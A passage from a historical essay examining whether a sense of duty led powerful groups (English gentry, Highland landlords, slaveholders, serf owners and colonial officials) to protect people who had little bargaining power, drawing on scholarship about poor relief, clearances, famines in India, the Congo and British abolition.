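Tocqueville came from an old noble family, and his contrast makes the nobility look good. He was more critical in a later book, *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), where he argued that French lords had once governed their districts and looked after the poor in them. When royal officials took over governing, the lords kept their privileges but came to feel free of their old obligations. If he was right, their sense of duty depended on having a role among their peasants.

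### Charity under threat of riot

Thompson thought that historians of eighteenth-century England had believed too much of what the gentry wrote about themselves. He quoted Harold Perkin's description of county life revolving around the big house, and compared it with a similar description of slave-owners in colonial Brazil. He noted that both show society as it looks from above.

In Thompson's account, the English gentry saw little of the poor. They walled their parks and left stewards to collect the rents and tenant farmers to hire the workers. They appeared on chosen occasions to roast an ox, plead for a condemned man's life or give away food in a bad year. Thompson called this theatre. It took little money or effort and earned them a great deal of deference. When bread was expensive, people blamed millers and dealers, and landowners who profited from high grain prices could present themselves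 as the people's protectors.

The poor also forced some of this generosity out of the rich. They sent anonymous threats, burned haystacks and rioted over food. In Somerset in 1753, gentlemen calmed a crowd by asking what it wanted. They promised to prosecute the millers and bakers, and to buy up corn and sell it in small quantities. The gentlemen may have felt they were giving, but Thompson thought that to the crowd it was "an act of getting". He concluded that the poor imposed some of the duties of paternalism on the rich.

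E. P. Thompson argued that the gentry acted mainly out of fear and concern for their reputation, although he accepted that some of them belonged to a genuine paternalist tradition. Critics such as Peter King objected that he left out the middling farmers and tradesmen, who decided most of what the poor received. John Bohstedt saw food riots more as practical bargaining than as a defence of shared moral customs. Neither objection implies that conscience influenced the gentry more than Thompson thought.

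Tax-funded poor relief offers a way to test the link with riots. A 1601 law required each English parish to tax its property owners to support its poor. The judge Sir Matthew Hale defended such spending in 1683 by warning that among many very poor people "the Rich cannot long or safely continue to be wealthy". Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish*, compared relief and food riots in 39 counties from the late seventeenth to the early nineteenth century. They estimated that raising relief per person by one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties typically differed, cut food riots by about half.

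The effect disappeared in the early nineteenth century, and after 1815 counties that gave more relief had more riots. The result for the earlier period is also somewhat fragile, because Greif and Iyigun found no reliable effect when they used all the years and allowed for general changes over time. The effect returned only when they left out the last period. They were also testing whether relief prevented riots, while Thompson claimed that the threat of riots produced relief, so their figures are consistent with his claim but don't prove it.

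Farmers' need for workers also played a part. The economic historian George Boyer argued that grain farmers used poor relief, which other ratepayers helped pay for, to keep labourers in the parish over the winter so that they would be there for the harvest.

By 1830 threshing machines were taking over much of the winter work, and labourers in the south and east rose in the Captain Swing riots. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) links the unrest to labour-saving machinery and counts more than 3,000 incidents, including arson and machine-breaking, in 45 counties. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots had frightened landowners, but that fear gave labourers no lasting protection, and in 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law that cut relief sharply.

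Votes seem to have protected the poor better than noblesse oblige did. For most of the nineteenth century, property owners had extra votes for the local boards that ran poor relief, the ballot was not secret, and magistrates sat on the boards without election. A reform in 1894 ended these arrangements. Chapman (2020), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, found that relief then increased more in districts with greater inequality. Noblesse oblige would predict smaller increases there, because the landowners who stood furthest above their neighbours should already have provided for the poor out of a sense of duty.

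### Highland landlords stop needing people

In all these English cases, landowners still needed labourers or had reason to fear them. The Scottish Highlands come closer to a test of what happens when that need ends.

Highland chiefs had valued their tenants as fighting men until the government broke the clans' military power after the Jacobite rising of 1745–46. Landlords then found other uses for them. They raised regiments for the British army by promising land in return for service. By 1815, according to the historian Tom Devine (1987), some 25,000 to 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands were making kelp, an alkali from seaweed used by soap and glass factories.

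| Period | What landlords wanted from tenants | What landlords typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1746 | Fighting men | Kept many families on clan land |
| About 1760 to 1815 | Recruits, kelp workers and fishermen | Moved people to the coast to make room for sheep, and opposed emigration |
| 1815 to 1846 | Less and less, as kelp and cattle prices fell | Cleared more land and stopped opposing emigration |
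| 1846 to 1856 | Almost nothing, and they feared the cost of feeding them | Gave or supported some relief, then evicted people and paid for their passage abroad |

*Debating the Highland Clearances* (Richards 2007) describes how, until 1815, almost all Highland landlords tried to stop their tenants from emigrating. Many supported an 1803 law that required more space and food on emigrant ships. They cited the passengers' welfare, but the law also raised the fare beyond what many tenants could pay. Half a century later, when landlords no longer needed the tenants, they were buying the tickets themselves and describing emigration as a kindness.

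Sheep farmers from the south could pay far higher rents than small tenants, and they needed only one shepherd for about 600 animals. Devine writes that the tenants "rapidly ceased to have much economic value". Most tenants held their land from year to year without a lease, so a landlord could remove them with a writ from the local court. They could no longer bargain and rarely managed to resist for long.

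### The Sutherland estate

The largest clearances took place on the estate of Elizabeth, Countess of Sutherland. Her husband drew a huge income from an English canal and was among the richest men in Britain, so the couple could have afforded to leave the tenants where they were. In 1799, when too few tenants had enlisted in a new regiment, she had written that those who refused were of no more use to her than sheep. Between about 1810 and 1825 the estate moved 8,000 to 9,000 people from the inland glens to the coast. The number of sheep in the county rose from about 15,000 in 1811 to 130,000 in 1820.

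The family saw all this as improvement. Their chief agent, James Loch, published a defence in 1820, arguing that the interior suited only sheep and that the people there lived in idleness and frequent hunger. He claimed they would learn to fish on the coast and prosper. Patrick Sellar, who carried out some of the evictions and leased one of the new sheep farms, also described the plan as humane. He said the new plots would be small enough to force people to take up fishing.

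Some of their case was sound. Devine agrees that the Highlands were very poor long before the clearances, and the estate invested large amounts in fishing villages. But the tenants did not want to go. In 1813 and 1814 the men evicting them pulled down or burned houses so that nobody could move back in. A court tried Sellar for culpable homicide in 1816 and acquitted him. The fishing villages survived, though their residents remained very poor, and the estate's population later fell.

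The Sutherlands' wish to be good seems to have changed how they removed people, but not whether they did it. They could have evicted families and provided nothing, but they spent years planning the resettlement and provided harbours and houses. If the resettlement was an excuse, in the sense of the three-number model, the family may have spent a great deal to think well of themselves while still taking the land. They may also have sincerely overestimated the fishing.

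Landlords also had two easier excuses, both on Albert Bandura's list: euphemism and spreading the responsibility. They called the evictions "removals", and the harsher word "clearance" became common only in the 1840s. They left the work to factors, as Highland estate managers were called. Even some of the victims seem to have accepted this second excuse, since the Gaelic poet Sorley Maclean complained that songs of the period blamed the factor more than the landlord.

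The clearances caused injuries and great distress, but Richards finds it hard to identify a single death that the evictors directly caused. This is roughly what we would expect from Hume's account of powerless creatures. Conscience may not fully explain the evictors' restraint, because the law still punished killing and Sellar had stood trial.

### The famine of the 1840s

In 1846 blight ruined the potato crop and left most people in the Highlands destitute. Landlords no longer needed them, yet far fewer died than in Ireland. One of Devine's main questions in *Climax of Clearance* (2023) is why. Part of the reason is that the famine was smaller, with at most 200,000 people at serious risk. Charity from the rest of Britain also arrived quickly, some landlords bought food for their tenants, and government officials pressed others to do the same, so people with almost no leverage received help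 that kept them alive.

The help did not last. A charity called the Central Board ran much of the relief from 1847 to 1850 and made it harder to get, fearing that free food would make people lazy. On the island of Tiree, people received a quarter as much food in 1848 as in 1847, despite "much destitution", according to the local history site Tiree Genealogy. In 1849, 41% of the islanders still depended on the Board.

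Landlords feared that they would have to feed these people indefinitely. Devine lists refusing famine relief among the ways they pressured tenants. Many offered tenants a choice between eviction alone and eviction with a paid passage to North America or Australia. Between 1846 and 1856, about 16,000 people accepted help from landlords or charities to emigrate. High Life Highland's *The Highland potato famine* describes a list of families, about eighty people, who left the Lochiel estate for Australia on one day in October 1853. Landowners paid, and a charity organised the journey. Some people still regard that charity as a respectable front for further clearances.

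The emigrants may have been better off in Australia than in a Highland village without potatoes, and many left willingly. But the fact that landlords paid for their passage doesn't show that they acted out of duty, since a landlord who only wanted the land back would have paid too.

### Landlords who held out

A few landlords kept their tenants when clearing them would have paid better.

- John Mackenzie, a physician, managed the Gairloch estate in the north-west and refused to replace its small farms with sheep. He had studied small-scale farming in Belgium and tried to teach the tenants to grow several crops a year. His biographer reckoned that eviction would have at least doubled the family's income. The experiment failed, and the estate came close to bankruptcy.
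- David Stewart of Garth, a soldier who wrote in defence of the Highlanders, urged other landlords in 1819 to keep their people. Two years later he inherited indebted estates in Perthshire that had relied on profits from the family's slave plantations in the Caribbean. By 1824 he was urging his own tenants to emigrate, and he refused to give them leases. He became a colonial governor in St Lucia, died soon after he arrived, and left the estates bankrupt.
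- Norman MacLeod, a clan chief on Skye, spent heavily on food for the hungry in 1847 and ruined himself. The clan's own history, on the website of Clan MacLeod, also blames costly work on his castle and failed farming ventures. It credits him with saving the estate through self-denial. According to Clan MacLeod USA, his father had cleared large areas for sheep, so the family may have caused some of the hunger that he relieved.

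These men show that some landlords would accept a real loss for people who had become a burden to them. Sympathy and clan loyalty may explain this just as well as self-image does. Stewart's case is less encouraging. He had publicly committed himself to the traditional way of life, but gave up much of it within a few years, once he had to pay for it himself.

Landlords who keep unprofitable tenants are also more likely to lose their land. In the Highlands many estates passed to rich outsiders, who had no history with the people living there. In 1851 one of these buyers, Colonel John Gordon of Cluny, shipped more than 1,500 people from his islands to Canada, where many arrived destitute. So tenants could lose their protection even if no landlord became less kind. But Richards points out that many of the old families went bankrupt through their own extravagance, so we can't say how often landlords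 lost their land because they were kind.

The Highlands aren't a clean test, because keeping tenants also meant giving up the higher rent from sheep farming, and many landlords were deep in debt. The Sutherlands are the best evidence that money wasn't the whole explanation, since they evicted tenants despite being rich.

In 1886 Parliament gave crofters, the region's small tenants, lasting protection by granting them secure possession of their land. By then crofters had organised, refused to pay rent and gained the vote, and the public had come to support them.

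### American slaveholders

In 1853 the next Duchess of Sutherland helped lead an appeal by British women against American slavery. Karl Marx replied in a newspaper article that her family had grown rich by ruining the Highlanders. Harriet Beecher Stowe, who had written *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, defended the family's improvements. The duchess was no doubt sincere about slavery, but condemning it didn't require any change on her own estate.

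Slaveholders also claimed a duty to care for their dependants. Writers such as George Fitzhugh argued that masters looked after their workers in sickness and old age, while northern factory owners dismissed theirs. Tocqueville had made a similar argument about the old aristocracy. The slaveholders' case can show whether belief in this duty protected people when selling them would bring in more money. Slaveholders as a class never stopped needing labour, though, so it can't show what happens when that need ends.

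The historian Eugene Genovese took that belief seriously in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974). He argued that paternalism helped masters to justify slavery to themselves and to control the people they owned, and that it encouraged cruelty as well as kindness. Enslaved people also used the masters' claim to have duties, by treating food, Sundays off and garden plots as things they were owed, and many masters gave way. Heron had similarly complained that the tenants of Winchester had turned favours into rights. But no court would enforce the claims of enslaved people, and a master could withdraw what he had granted whenever he liked.

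Genovese also linked better treatment to planters' need for workers. After Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, planters could no longer replace workers from Africa, so they had a stronger reason to keep the people they owned healthy and to let them raise children. Better food and housing are therefore weak evidence that planters acted from conscience.

In Virginia and Maryland, many owners had more enslaved workers than they could profitably use, while cotton planters further south would pay high prices for them. Walter Johnson, in *Soul by Soul* (1999), put the number of sales across state lines in the decades before the Civil War at about two-thirds of a million. A quarter of these sales broke up a first marriage, and half broke up a nuclear family. Johnson found that slaveholders could quite easily take part in this trade and still believe they were kind. Buyers described a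 purchase as a rescue, and sellers blamed their debts, the slave's behaviour or the trader.

Michael Tadman, who studied slave traders' records, concluded that most owners who sold to the traders were not forced to by debt or a death in the family. He suggested that many masters thought of themselves as kind because they treated a few favourites well, such as a driver or a nurse, while paying little attention to the feelings of the rest. If so, a master could sell many of his slaves and still think well of himself because he was kind to a few others. James Oakes went further in *The Ruling Race* (1982), arguing that most slaveholders were ambitious businessmen and only a minority were paternalists.

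Even people with unusually demanding consciences sold slaves. In 1838 the Jesuits of Maryland, whose plantations were doing badly, sold 272 people to buyers in Louisiana and used part of the money to support Georgetown College. Their superior in Rome had insisted that families stay together and be able to practise their religion. The Maryland Jesuits did not make sure of either, and the sale separated some families. As on the Sutherland estate, conscience influenced the terms on which people had to leave but was not enough to ensure that those terms were kept.

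Old slaves could offer their owners almost nothing, so their treatment comes closest to showing how the powerful treat people they no longer need. Some states required owners to support them, and many owners did. In his *Narrative* (1845), Frederick Douglass accused his former master Thomas Auld of leaving Douglass's aged grandmother alone in a hut in the woods. When they met again in 1877, Auld told him that she had belonged to a relative, and that Auld had brought her home and cared for her until she died. Douglass accepted the correction. Although she had no power over either slaveholder, one took her in after the other had abandoned her as no longer useful.

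Few owners gave up much more than this. One who did was Robert Carter III of Virginia, who in 1791 began freeing more than 450 people against the wishes of his neighbours and some of his family. Most of the other great Virginia planters, including some who called slavery wrong, did not follow his example.

### Russian serf owners

In the middle of the nineteenth century, private landowners in Russia held more than 20 million serfs. Since 1734 the law had required owners to feed their serfs in a famine, but officials seldom enforced it. Peter Kolchin, who compared Russian serfdom with American slavery in *Unfree Labor* (1987), found the Russian nobles less paternalistic than the American slaveholders. Many lived far from their estates and thought of their serfs mainly as a source of income. The serfs gained something from this neglect, because they ran more of their village life themselves.

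Serfdom ended while landowners still depended on it, so we can't see how they would have treated serfs they no longer needed. Fear was one reason for ending it. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. But the terms of the 1861 emancipation show what landowners tried to keep. Former serfs received land, which they had to pay for over 49 years, and landowners often kept part of the land the serfs had been farming, especially where the soil was rich. Most of the more than one million household serfs, such as cooks, coachmen and nursemaids, received no land.

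## Did belief in a civilising duty protect colonial subjects?

Trusteeship is the doctrine that a colonial power holds authority for the benefit of the people it rules. By the early twentieth century, most European governments with colonies professed it, and many of their officials believed it. The conduct of these officials is a useful test of whether a wish to be good protects people with little leverage, because their subjects could not vote them out and seldom had the weapons to expel them. The officials also came from far away and expected to retire at home.

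Colonial rule is an imperfect test because governments needed taxes, soldiers and often labour from their colonies. Officials in India also feared another rebellion after the one in 1857, and colonial officials everywhere had critics in parliaments and newspapers at home. But a landless labourer in a drought could offer officials almost nothing and do them little harm, so famines are a fairly good test of how much their sense of duty protected him.

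### Burke's trust and Lugard's

On 1 December 1783 Edmund Burke spoke in the House of Commons for a bill to transfer the government of British India from the East India Company to commissioners answerable to Parliament. The Company was a trading firm that ruled about thirty million people. Burke granted that it had paid for its charter, but he argued that all power over other people "ought to be some way or other exercised ultimately for their benefit". He concluded that such power was a trust, so whoever held it had to account for it to somebody and should lose it if he used it for other ends.

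Burke blamed the conduct of the Company's men in India on their situation rather than their character. He told the House that the boys it sent out were no worse than the boys in English schools. Earlier conquerors had settled in India, so they and their children had to live with whatever they ruined. The English arrived young, made few friends among Indians and took their fortunes home before they could see the consequences. In England they married into leading families and entered Parliament. A reformer who tried to protect Indians would therefore offend people powerful enough to hurt him, and the Indians he helped would be unable even to thank him.

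The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it. Burke's opponents said that his party wanted the Company's patronage for itself, and the bill would have given power to his political allies.

Frederick Lugard, a soldier who became governor of Nigeria, wrote the best-known later statement of the doctrine, *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). He admitted that Europeans would never develop Africa out of "pure philanthropy". He said they were there to benefit Europe's industrial classes as well as Africans, and he thought a good administration could do both. He could point to real achievements, above all the end of large-scale slave-raiding in northern Nigeria.

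Lugard had much less to say than Burke about who would judge the trustee. He noted that the first British governors in tropical Africa had worked almost free of the ministers, councils and newspapers that restrained governors elsewhere, and he admired the initiative this allowed them. He argued that Indians and Egyptians who wanted the British to leave had learned to value liberty from the British, so "Their very discontent is a measure of their progress." An official who reasons like this can take both gratitude and protest as proof that he is doing well. The Spectator's article *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922) praised Lugard's sincere consideration for subject peoples.

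### One official, two famines

In 1873 the rains failed in Bihar, in north-eastern India. The government decided to save lives whatever the cost, and put Sir Richard Temple in charge of relief. He spent 40 million rupees on 450,000 tons of rice from Burma and another 22.5 million on relief. Officials inspected villages to find people who needed food or work, which they had not done in earlier famines.

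Very few people died in the area Temple supplied, although some estimates put deaths in outlying areas and neighbouring princely states in the hundreds of thousands. When the rains returned, labourers were fit enough to go back to their fields, which Temple took as proof that relief had not made them dependent. But the famine was milder than officials had feared, 100,000 tons of grain were left over, and other British officials attacked Temple for extravagance.

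A much larger drought struck southern and western India in 1876. The provincial government of Madras began to buy grain, and the Government of India objected. William Digby's contemporary account, *Famine Campaign in Southern India*, says that a purchase of 30,000 tons was rumoured to be 300,000. In January 1877 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple south to control spending.

This time Temple cut the pay on relief works, where able-bodied people had to work for their food. Environment & Society Portal's *Government response* gives the new rate for a man's full day of hard work as one pound of grain and one anna, a small coin, with slightly less money for women and children. The stated reason was that higher pay might make people dependent, although Temple thought he had disproved this in Bihar. Several officials protested, but Lytton backed Temple.

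Temple and Lytton had arguments for thinking this was right. Adam Smith had written that free trade in grain eases a shortage better than a government can, and Thomas Malthus that generous relief makes the poor more numerous. Lytton's government added that trying to save every life would lead to debt and taxes that eventually did more harm than the famine. Someone who accepted all this could cut a starving man's food and believe he was acting responsibly. The British press gave its readers other excuses. Kathleen Frederickson, a literary scholar, found that it blamed the famine on overpopulation, or suggested that more railways would prevent enough deaths to lighten Britain's responsibility.

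Temple's character can't have changed much in three years, so it doesn't easily explain why he acted so differently in the two famines. His superiors, however, wanted him to save lives in 1874 and money in 1877. He became governor of Bombay soon afterwards. Indian taxpayers provided most of the money in both famines, so Temple's generosity in Bihar took nothing from his own pocket, though it did damage his reputation.

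Appeals to humanity had little effect on the policy. David Hall-Matthews (2008), in *Inaccurate Conceptions*, found that officials gave little weight to objections of principle against leaving famine to the market, but more to specific criticisms based on evidence. The chief health officer in Madras, William Cornish, argued that a man could not do heavy work on a pound of grain a day, and within a few months the Madras government raised the ration part of the way to the level he recommended. In terms of the three-number model, he had made the excuse harder to maintain, because officials could go on believing in free trade but could less easily believe that the workers were getting enough to eat.

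### How many people died, and why

In *The Demography of Indian Famines* (1992), the demographer Arup Maharatna compared earlier estimates of the deaths with his own. The table combines both sets of estimates and includes a wider range for Bengal from other scholars.

| Famine | Relief policy | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–78 | Temple's reduced wage in the south and west | 5.6 to 8.2 million |
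| 1896–97 | Famine Codes | 2.6 to 5.2 million |
| 1899–1900 | Famine Codes, revised in 1898 | 3.0 to 4.4 million |
| 1907–08 | Famine Codes, revised again after 1901 | 2.1 to 3.2 million |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | Government did not invoke the Code | 0.8 to 3.8 million |

The older figures cover only deaths in districts that the government had declared to be in famine. Maharatna estimated deaths for the whole of India and corrected for those that village watchmen had failed to register. His results depend on which earlier years he treats as normal. For Bengal, he estimates 2.1 million deaths.

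The deaths of 1876–78 led the government to appoint a Famine Commission, which drafted a model code in 1880 for each province to adapt. Local officials first opened a small "test" work site. If enough people came, the officials declared a famine and opened large public works at subsistence wages. People who couldn't work received cash or cooked food, and farmers got loans and relief from land tax. But the codes were harsh. Officials sometimes put the first relief sites far away, to see whether people were desperate enough to walk there, and the government still refused to control food prices or trade.

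The Codes made relief depend less on a particular governor's generosity. Millions still died in the next famines, but death tolls fell, and India had no major famine between 1908 and 1943 even though it was not growing more food per person. Maharatna credits better relief, improved transport and a more varied economy, though we can't tell how much each contributed.

Historians disagree about how far to blame the British for famines in India. The Al Jazeera opinion piece *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years* argues that officials forced India to export food and knew what would happen. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks political accounts exaggerate the state's role. In his view, nineteenth-century officials knew too little to respond well, and famines became rarer as statistics and science improved. Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines*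 (2023) adds that caste discrimination kept the poorest away from safe water during droughts, and that the state was too weak to save everyone.

Lack of knowledge explains some of the deaths, but not the wage cut of 1877, since Temple had organised successful relief in Bihar three years earlier. The Bihar famine was smaller and covered a smaller area, so repeating the effort would have cost more. But the government could have paid more than a pound of grain a day, and Lytton found the money for a war in Afghanistan in 1878.

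### Bengal in 1943

The Bengal famine began without a severe drought. In 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which had supplied some of Bengal's rice. The British, fearing an invasion, removed rice stocks and boats from the coast, and wartime spending pushed up prices. The government in London then refused most requests for ships to carry grain to India.

Officials and employers in Calcutta arranged cheap food for "priority classes", such as workers in war industries, the railways and government offices, and few of them starved. Most of the dead were landless labourers, fishermen and other poor villagers, on whom the war effort did not depend. Access to cheap food closely matched people's leverage, since a strike by hungry munitions workers would have damaged the war effort.

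Bengal had a Famine Code, but its government never declared a famine. The governor explained privately that he did not have the food the Code would oblige him to provide. So officials could avoid the duty when it was hardest to meet by not declaring a famine. In August 1943 *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, printed photographs of the dying, which shocked readers around the world and pushed the authorities to do more. A new viceroy, Lord Wavell, brought in the army to distribute food that autumn.

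The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly enough food during the famine, but that inflation and panic had put it beyond the reach of the poor. Peter Bowbrick disputed this, arguing that supplies had fallen short. Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, also found a shortage, and mainly blamed the authorities' unwillingness to divert food and shipping from the war. On either view, the government could have saved many people by giving up some of its war effort. Defeating Japan and Germany was a serious moral aim, and ministers could honestly believe that it came first. But much of the suffering that resulted from that judgement fell on people with no vote in Britain.

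### Indian and British officers in a pandemic

British rule in India depended on district officers, who each governed perhaps a million people. Most were British, but a few were Indians who had passed the same examination. The economist Guo Xu compared the two groups in *Bureaucratic Representation and State Responsiveness during Times of Crisis*, a study of the 1918 influenza pandemic. According to the historian David Arnold, the pandemic killed at least twelve million people in India.

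Xu combined officers' personnel records with deaths in 1,271 towns from 1910 to 1925. The government regularly moved officers between districts, so it was partly chance whether a town had an Indian or a British officer when influenza arrived. He also compared towns on either side of district borders, which should have been alike in most other ways. Deaths were 15 percentage points lower in towns under Indian officers. The difference also appeared outside the towns, and Indian officers were more responsive in providing relief.

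Death rates were about the same under both groups of officers before and after the pandemic, according to the news site Scroll.in. This is evidence against the explanation that Indian officers were more capable because they had to overcome more obstacles to reach the post. If they had been better at everything, we would expect some difference in ordinary years too.

The gap could mean that Indian officers cared more about Indian lives, or that they better understood what was happening. ThePrint points to British officers' limited knowledge of local languages, and reports that the gap was largest among officers who had taken up their posts just before the pandemic, when local knowledge would have mattered most. That supports the second explanation more than the first, though the two are hard to separate, because an officer who can't talk to the sick is less likely to sympathise with them or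 to learn anything that would trouble his conscience.

The British and Indian officers answered to the same superiors and neither group faced an election, so formal accountability can't explain the difference in deaths. Many British officers presumably wanted to do good as sincerely as their Indian colleagues, yet more people died under them. But sharing an identity with the ruler is not enough to protect people. Elected Indian ministers ran much of Bengal's government in 1943, under a British governor, and did not prevent the famine.

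### Governors and their friends in London

Xu's other main study, *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), is about accountability. Until 1930 the minister in charge of the Colonial Office could appoint and promote governors much as he liked. Xu used records from 1854 to 1966 to find out what happened when a governor had social ties to the minister through family, aristocratic rank or education.

Ministers changed, so a governor could be connected to the minister one year and not the next. Xu's 2017 working paper uses these changes to compare each governor with himself. When governors were connected, they were more likely to be promoted to colonies that paid higher salaries. Once there, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Both the advantage in promotion and the poorer performance disappeared after the government abolished patronage.

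A new minister in London could change how much a governor's career depended on doing his job well, but presumably not his conscience. If his wish to be a good trustee had been driving his work, having a friend in high office should have made little difference to how well he did it.

The study measures revenue and spending, not the welfare of the people governed. Lower taxes may have suited some of them, depending on who got the exemptions. However, the effects seem to have lasted. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that once had more patronage governors are worse at raising taxes today.

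### Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium used the language of trusteeship to acquire a country. In 1876 he invited explorers and philanthropists to Brussels and founded an association to open central Africa to science and end the slave trade there. He then hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, who obtained treaties from hundreds of chiefs, few of whom can have understood that they were giving up their land. Leopold promised other governments free trade and protection for Africans. The United States recognised his claim in 1884 and the European powers soon followed. Without ever visiting, he became the personal ruler of the Congo Free State.

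In 1885 the state declared all "vacant" land its own, and in 1891 and 1892 it reserved the rubber and ivory for itself. Its soldiers and company agents set villages quotas of wild rubber, took women hostage until the men delivered it, and killed or mutilated people when villages fell short. Hunger and disease killed many more. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the decline range from about one million to more than ten million.

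Outside pressure ended Leopold's rule. Edmund Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping firm, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and carried back mostly guns and ammunition, and concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. Missionaries supplied testimony and photographs. The British Parliament protested in 1903, and Britain's consul, Roger Casement, travelled inland and confirmed the abuses. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry to clear his name, but in 1905 it also largely confirmed the abuses. With Britain and the United States pressing for change, Belgium took the colony from him in 1908 and paid him 50 million francs, which it described as recognition of his sacrifices for the Congo.

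Leopold probably cared far more about his reputation than about being good, and he had most of the state's papers burned before the handover. He is therefore weak evidence about sincere trustees. But he could not have acquired the Congo without many sincere people who wanted to believe him. They gave their approval to a man they could not control, and took more than twenty years to withdraw it. Leopold badly wanted the labour of the Congolese, but this did not protect them, because his agents could get it by force and treated workers as replaceable.

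### Colonies that wanted land

In Australia and much of North America, colonists mainly wanted land and brought in their own labour. The anthropologist Patrick Wolfe argued that this made settler colonies different from colonies that relied on local workers. A planter who needs local workers has some interest in keeping them alive, but a settler who wants a people's land gains from their absence. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Settlers could eliminate a people as a people by killing them, driving them onto reserves or absorbing their children into settler society.

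British governments knew that settlers were killing indigenous people and tried to stop it. In 1837 a parliamentary committee, led by veterans of the campaign against slavery, condemned the treatment of indigenous peoples across the empire and recommended appointing Protectors. The Port Phillip district of Australia, now Victoria, received a Chief Protector and four assistants to cover an area about the size of Great Britain. The Protectors could report killings, but courts generally refused to hear Aboriginal witnesses because they could not swear a Christian oath. Settlers resented the scheme, and the government closed it at the end of 1849. By then the district's Aboriginal population had fallen from perhaps 10,000 in 1835 to around 2,000. Disease caused many of these deaths, and nobody knows how many people the settlers killed.

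Colonial courts did sometimes punish the killers. In 1838 stockmen at Myall Creek in New South Wales murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people, and the colony's government prosecuted the men and hanged seven of them. The hangings outraged many colonists. Historians think later killers mostly took more care to hide what they did.

In later decades, officials called Protectors gained much greater power. In Queensland and Western Australia they could decide where Aboriginal people lived, whom they worked for and whom they married, and they took many children from their families. Many of them believed they were saving a dying race. Because Aboriginal people could not refuse this protection, the officials' wish to do good itself caused harm.

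Missionaries had more success in southern Africa. In 1895 Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company expected to take over the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana. Three of its rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, travelled to Britain with a missionary and spent weeks speaking to packed chapels and temperance meetings. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, then agreed to keep their lands under the Crown in return for a tax and a strip of land for Rhodes's railway. A few weeks later, men from the company's forces launched a disastrous raid on the Transvaal, which ended the company's hopes of getting the rest of the protectorate.

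The three rulers had no army that could have stopped the company, and British chapel-goers had nothing to gain from helping them. The case is therefore evidence that conscience can protect people. But Chamberlain gave up little, since much of the country was dry and the railway went ahead. He also had churchgoing voters to think about, and the rulers spoke for themselves to an audience that could hurt him at an election.

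### Were unneeded people safer?

Being needed for their labour did not make colonial subjects safe, as the Congo shows. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, it protected the Herero slightly but did not make anyone treat them well. When they rebelled in 1904, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed exterminating them, partly because the colony needed them as cattle herders and labourers. General Lothar von Trotha took command and drove them into the desert, and in October he ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found within German territory and drive out the women and children. The German government cancelled the order two months later, after criticism on moral and practical grounds. The army then forced the survivors to work in camps, where a large share of them died. Probably more than half of the Herero were dead by 1908.

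Northern Australia allows a comparison within one country. Cattle owners there came to depend on Aboriginal stockmen. They paid the men little or nothing but let their families live on the stations, often on the families' own ancestral land. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should receive equal pay from December 1968. Owners were already switching to trucks and helicopters, and they dismissed many of the workers, whose families then had to leave. They lost their homes when they were no longer useful to the owners, but they were not killed, as they might have been eighty years earlier. By 1968 the police would have investigated a massacre, and Aboriginal people had the vote and could claim welfare payments.

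An important objection is that competition for land drove the killing, rather than a lack of need for people. Settlers in Victoria killed Aboriginal people because they wanted the grass for their sheep, and because Aboriginal people resisted or speared the sheep. If competition was the cause, people whom the powerful neither need nor compete with might be fairly safe.

The deserts of central and western Australia offer some support for this. They were too dry for sheep or cattle, so few settlers came, and some families there had almost no contact with outsiders until the 1950s or later. The colonists did not need these people or want their land, and for a long time mostly left them alone. Then Britain needed somewhere to test nuclear weapons. In the early 1950s the Australian government moved people away from Maralinga, in the south of this region, but it assigned only a handful of patrol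 officers to find and warn the others across a vast area. Some families were still walking through the test lands after the explosions began.

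## Have people with no bargaining power ever been protected at a real cost?

The colonists gave up nothing by leaving Australia's desert families alone, so that case is weak evidence about conscience. A better test is whether powerful people have ever given up something valuable for people who could neither reward nor hurt them. The largest known case is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

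### What Britain gave up

Around 1800, British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic, and Britain's slave colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most British colonies. Until 1867, British governments also bribed, pressed and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop trading slaves.

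In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

Little of the 1.8% was government spending. The navy, diplomacy and courts took about 0.05%, and the payment to slave-owners in 1833 another 0.09%. The largest items are the lost business of the slave trade (0.55%) and lost exports to the West Indies (0.54%). The total therefore depends on how much trade Britain would have done if it had kept importing slaves, which nobody can know exactly. The separate items add up to 1.95%, slightly more than the stated total.

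Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money, although people notice a lost sale less than a tax. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Britain later paid slave-owners £20 million, which people at the time expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year.

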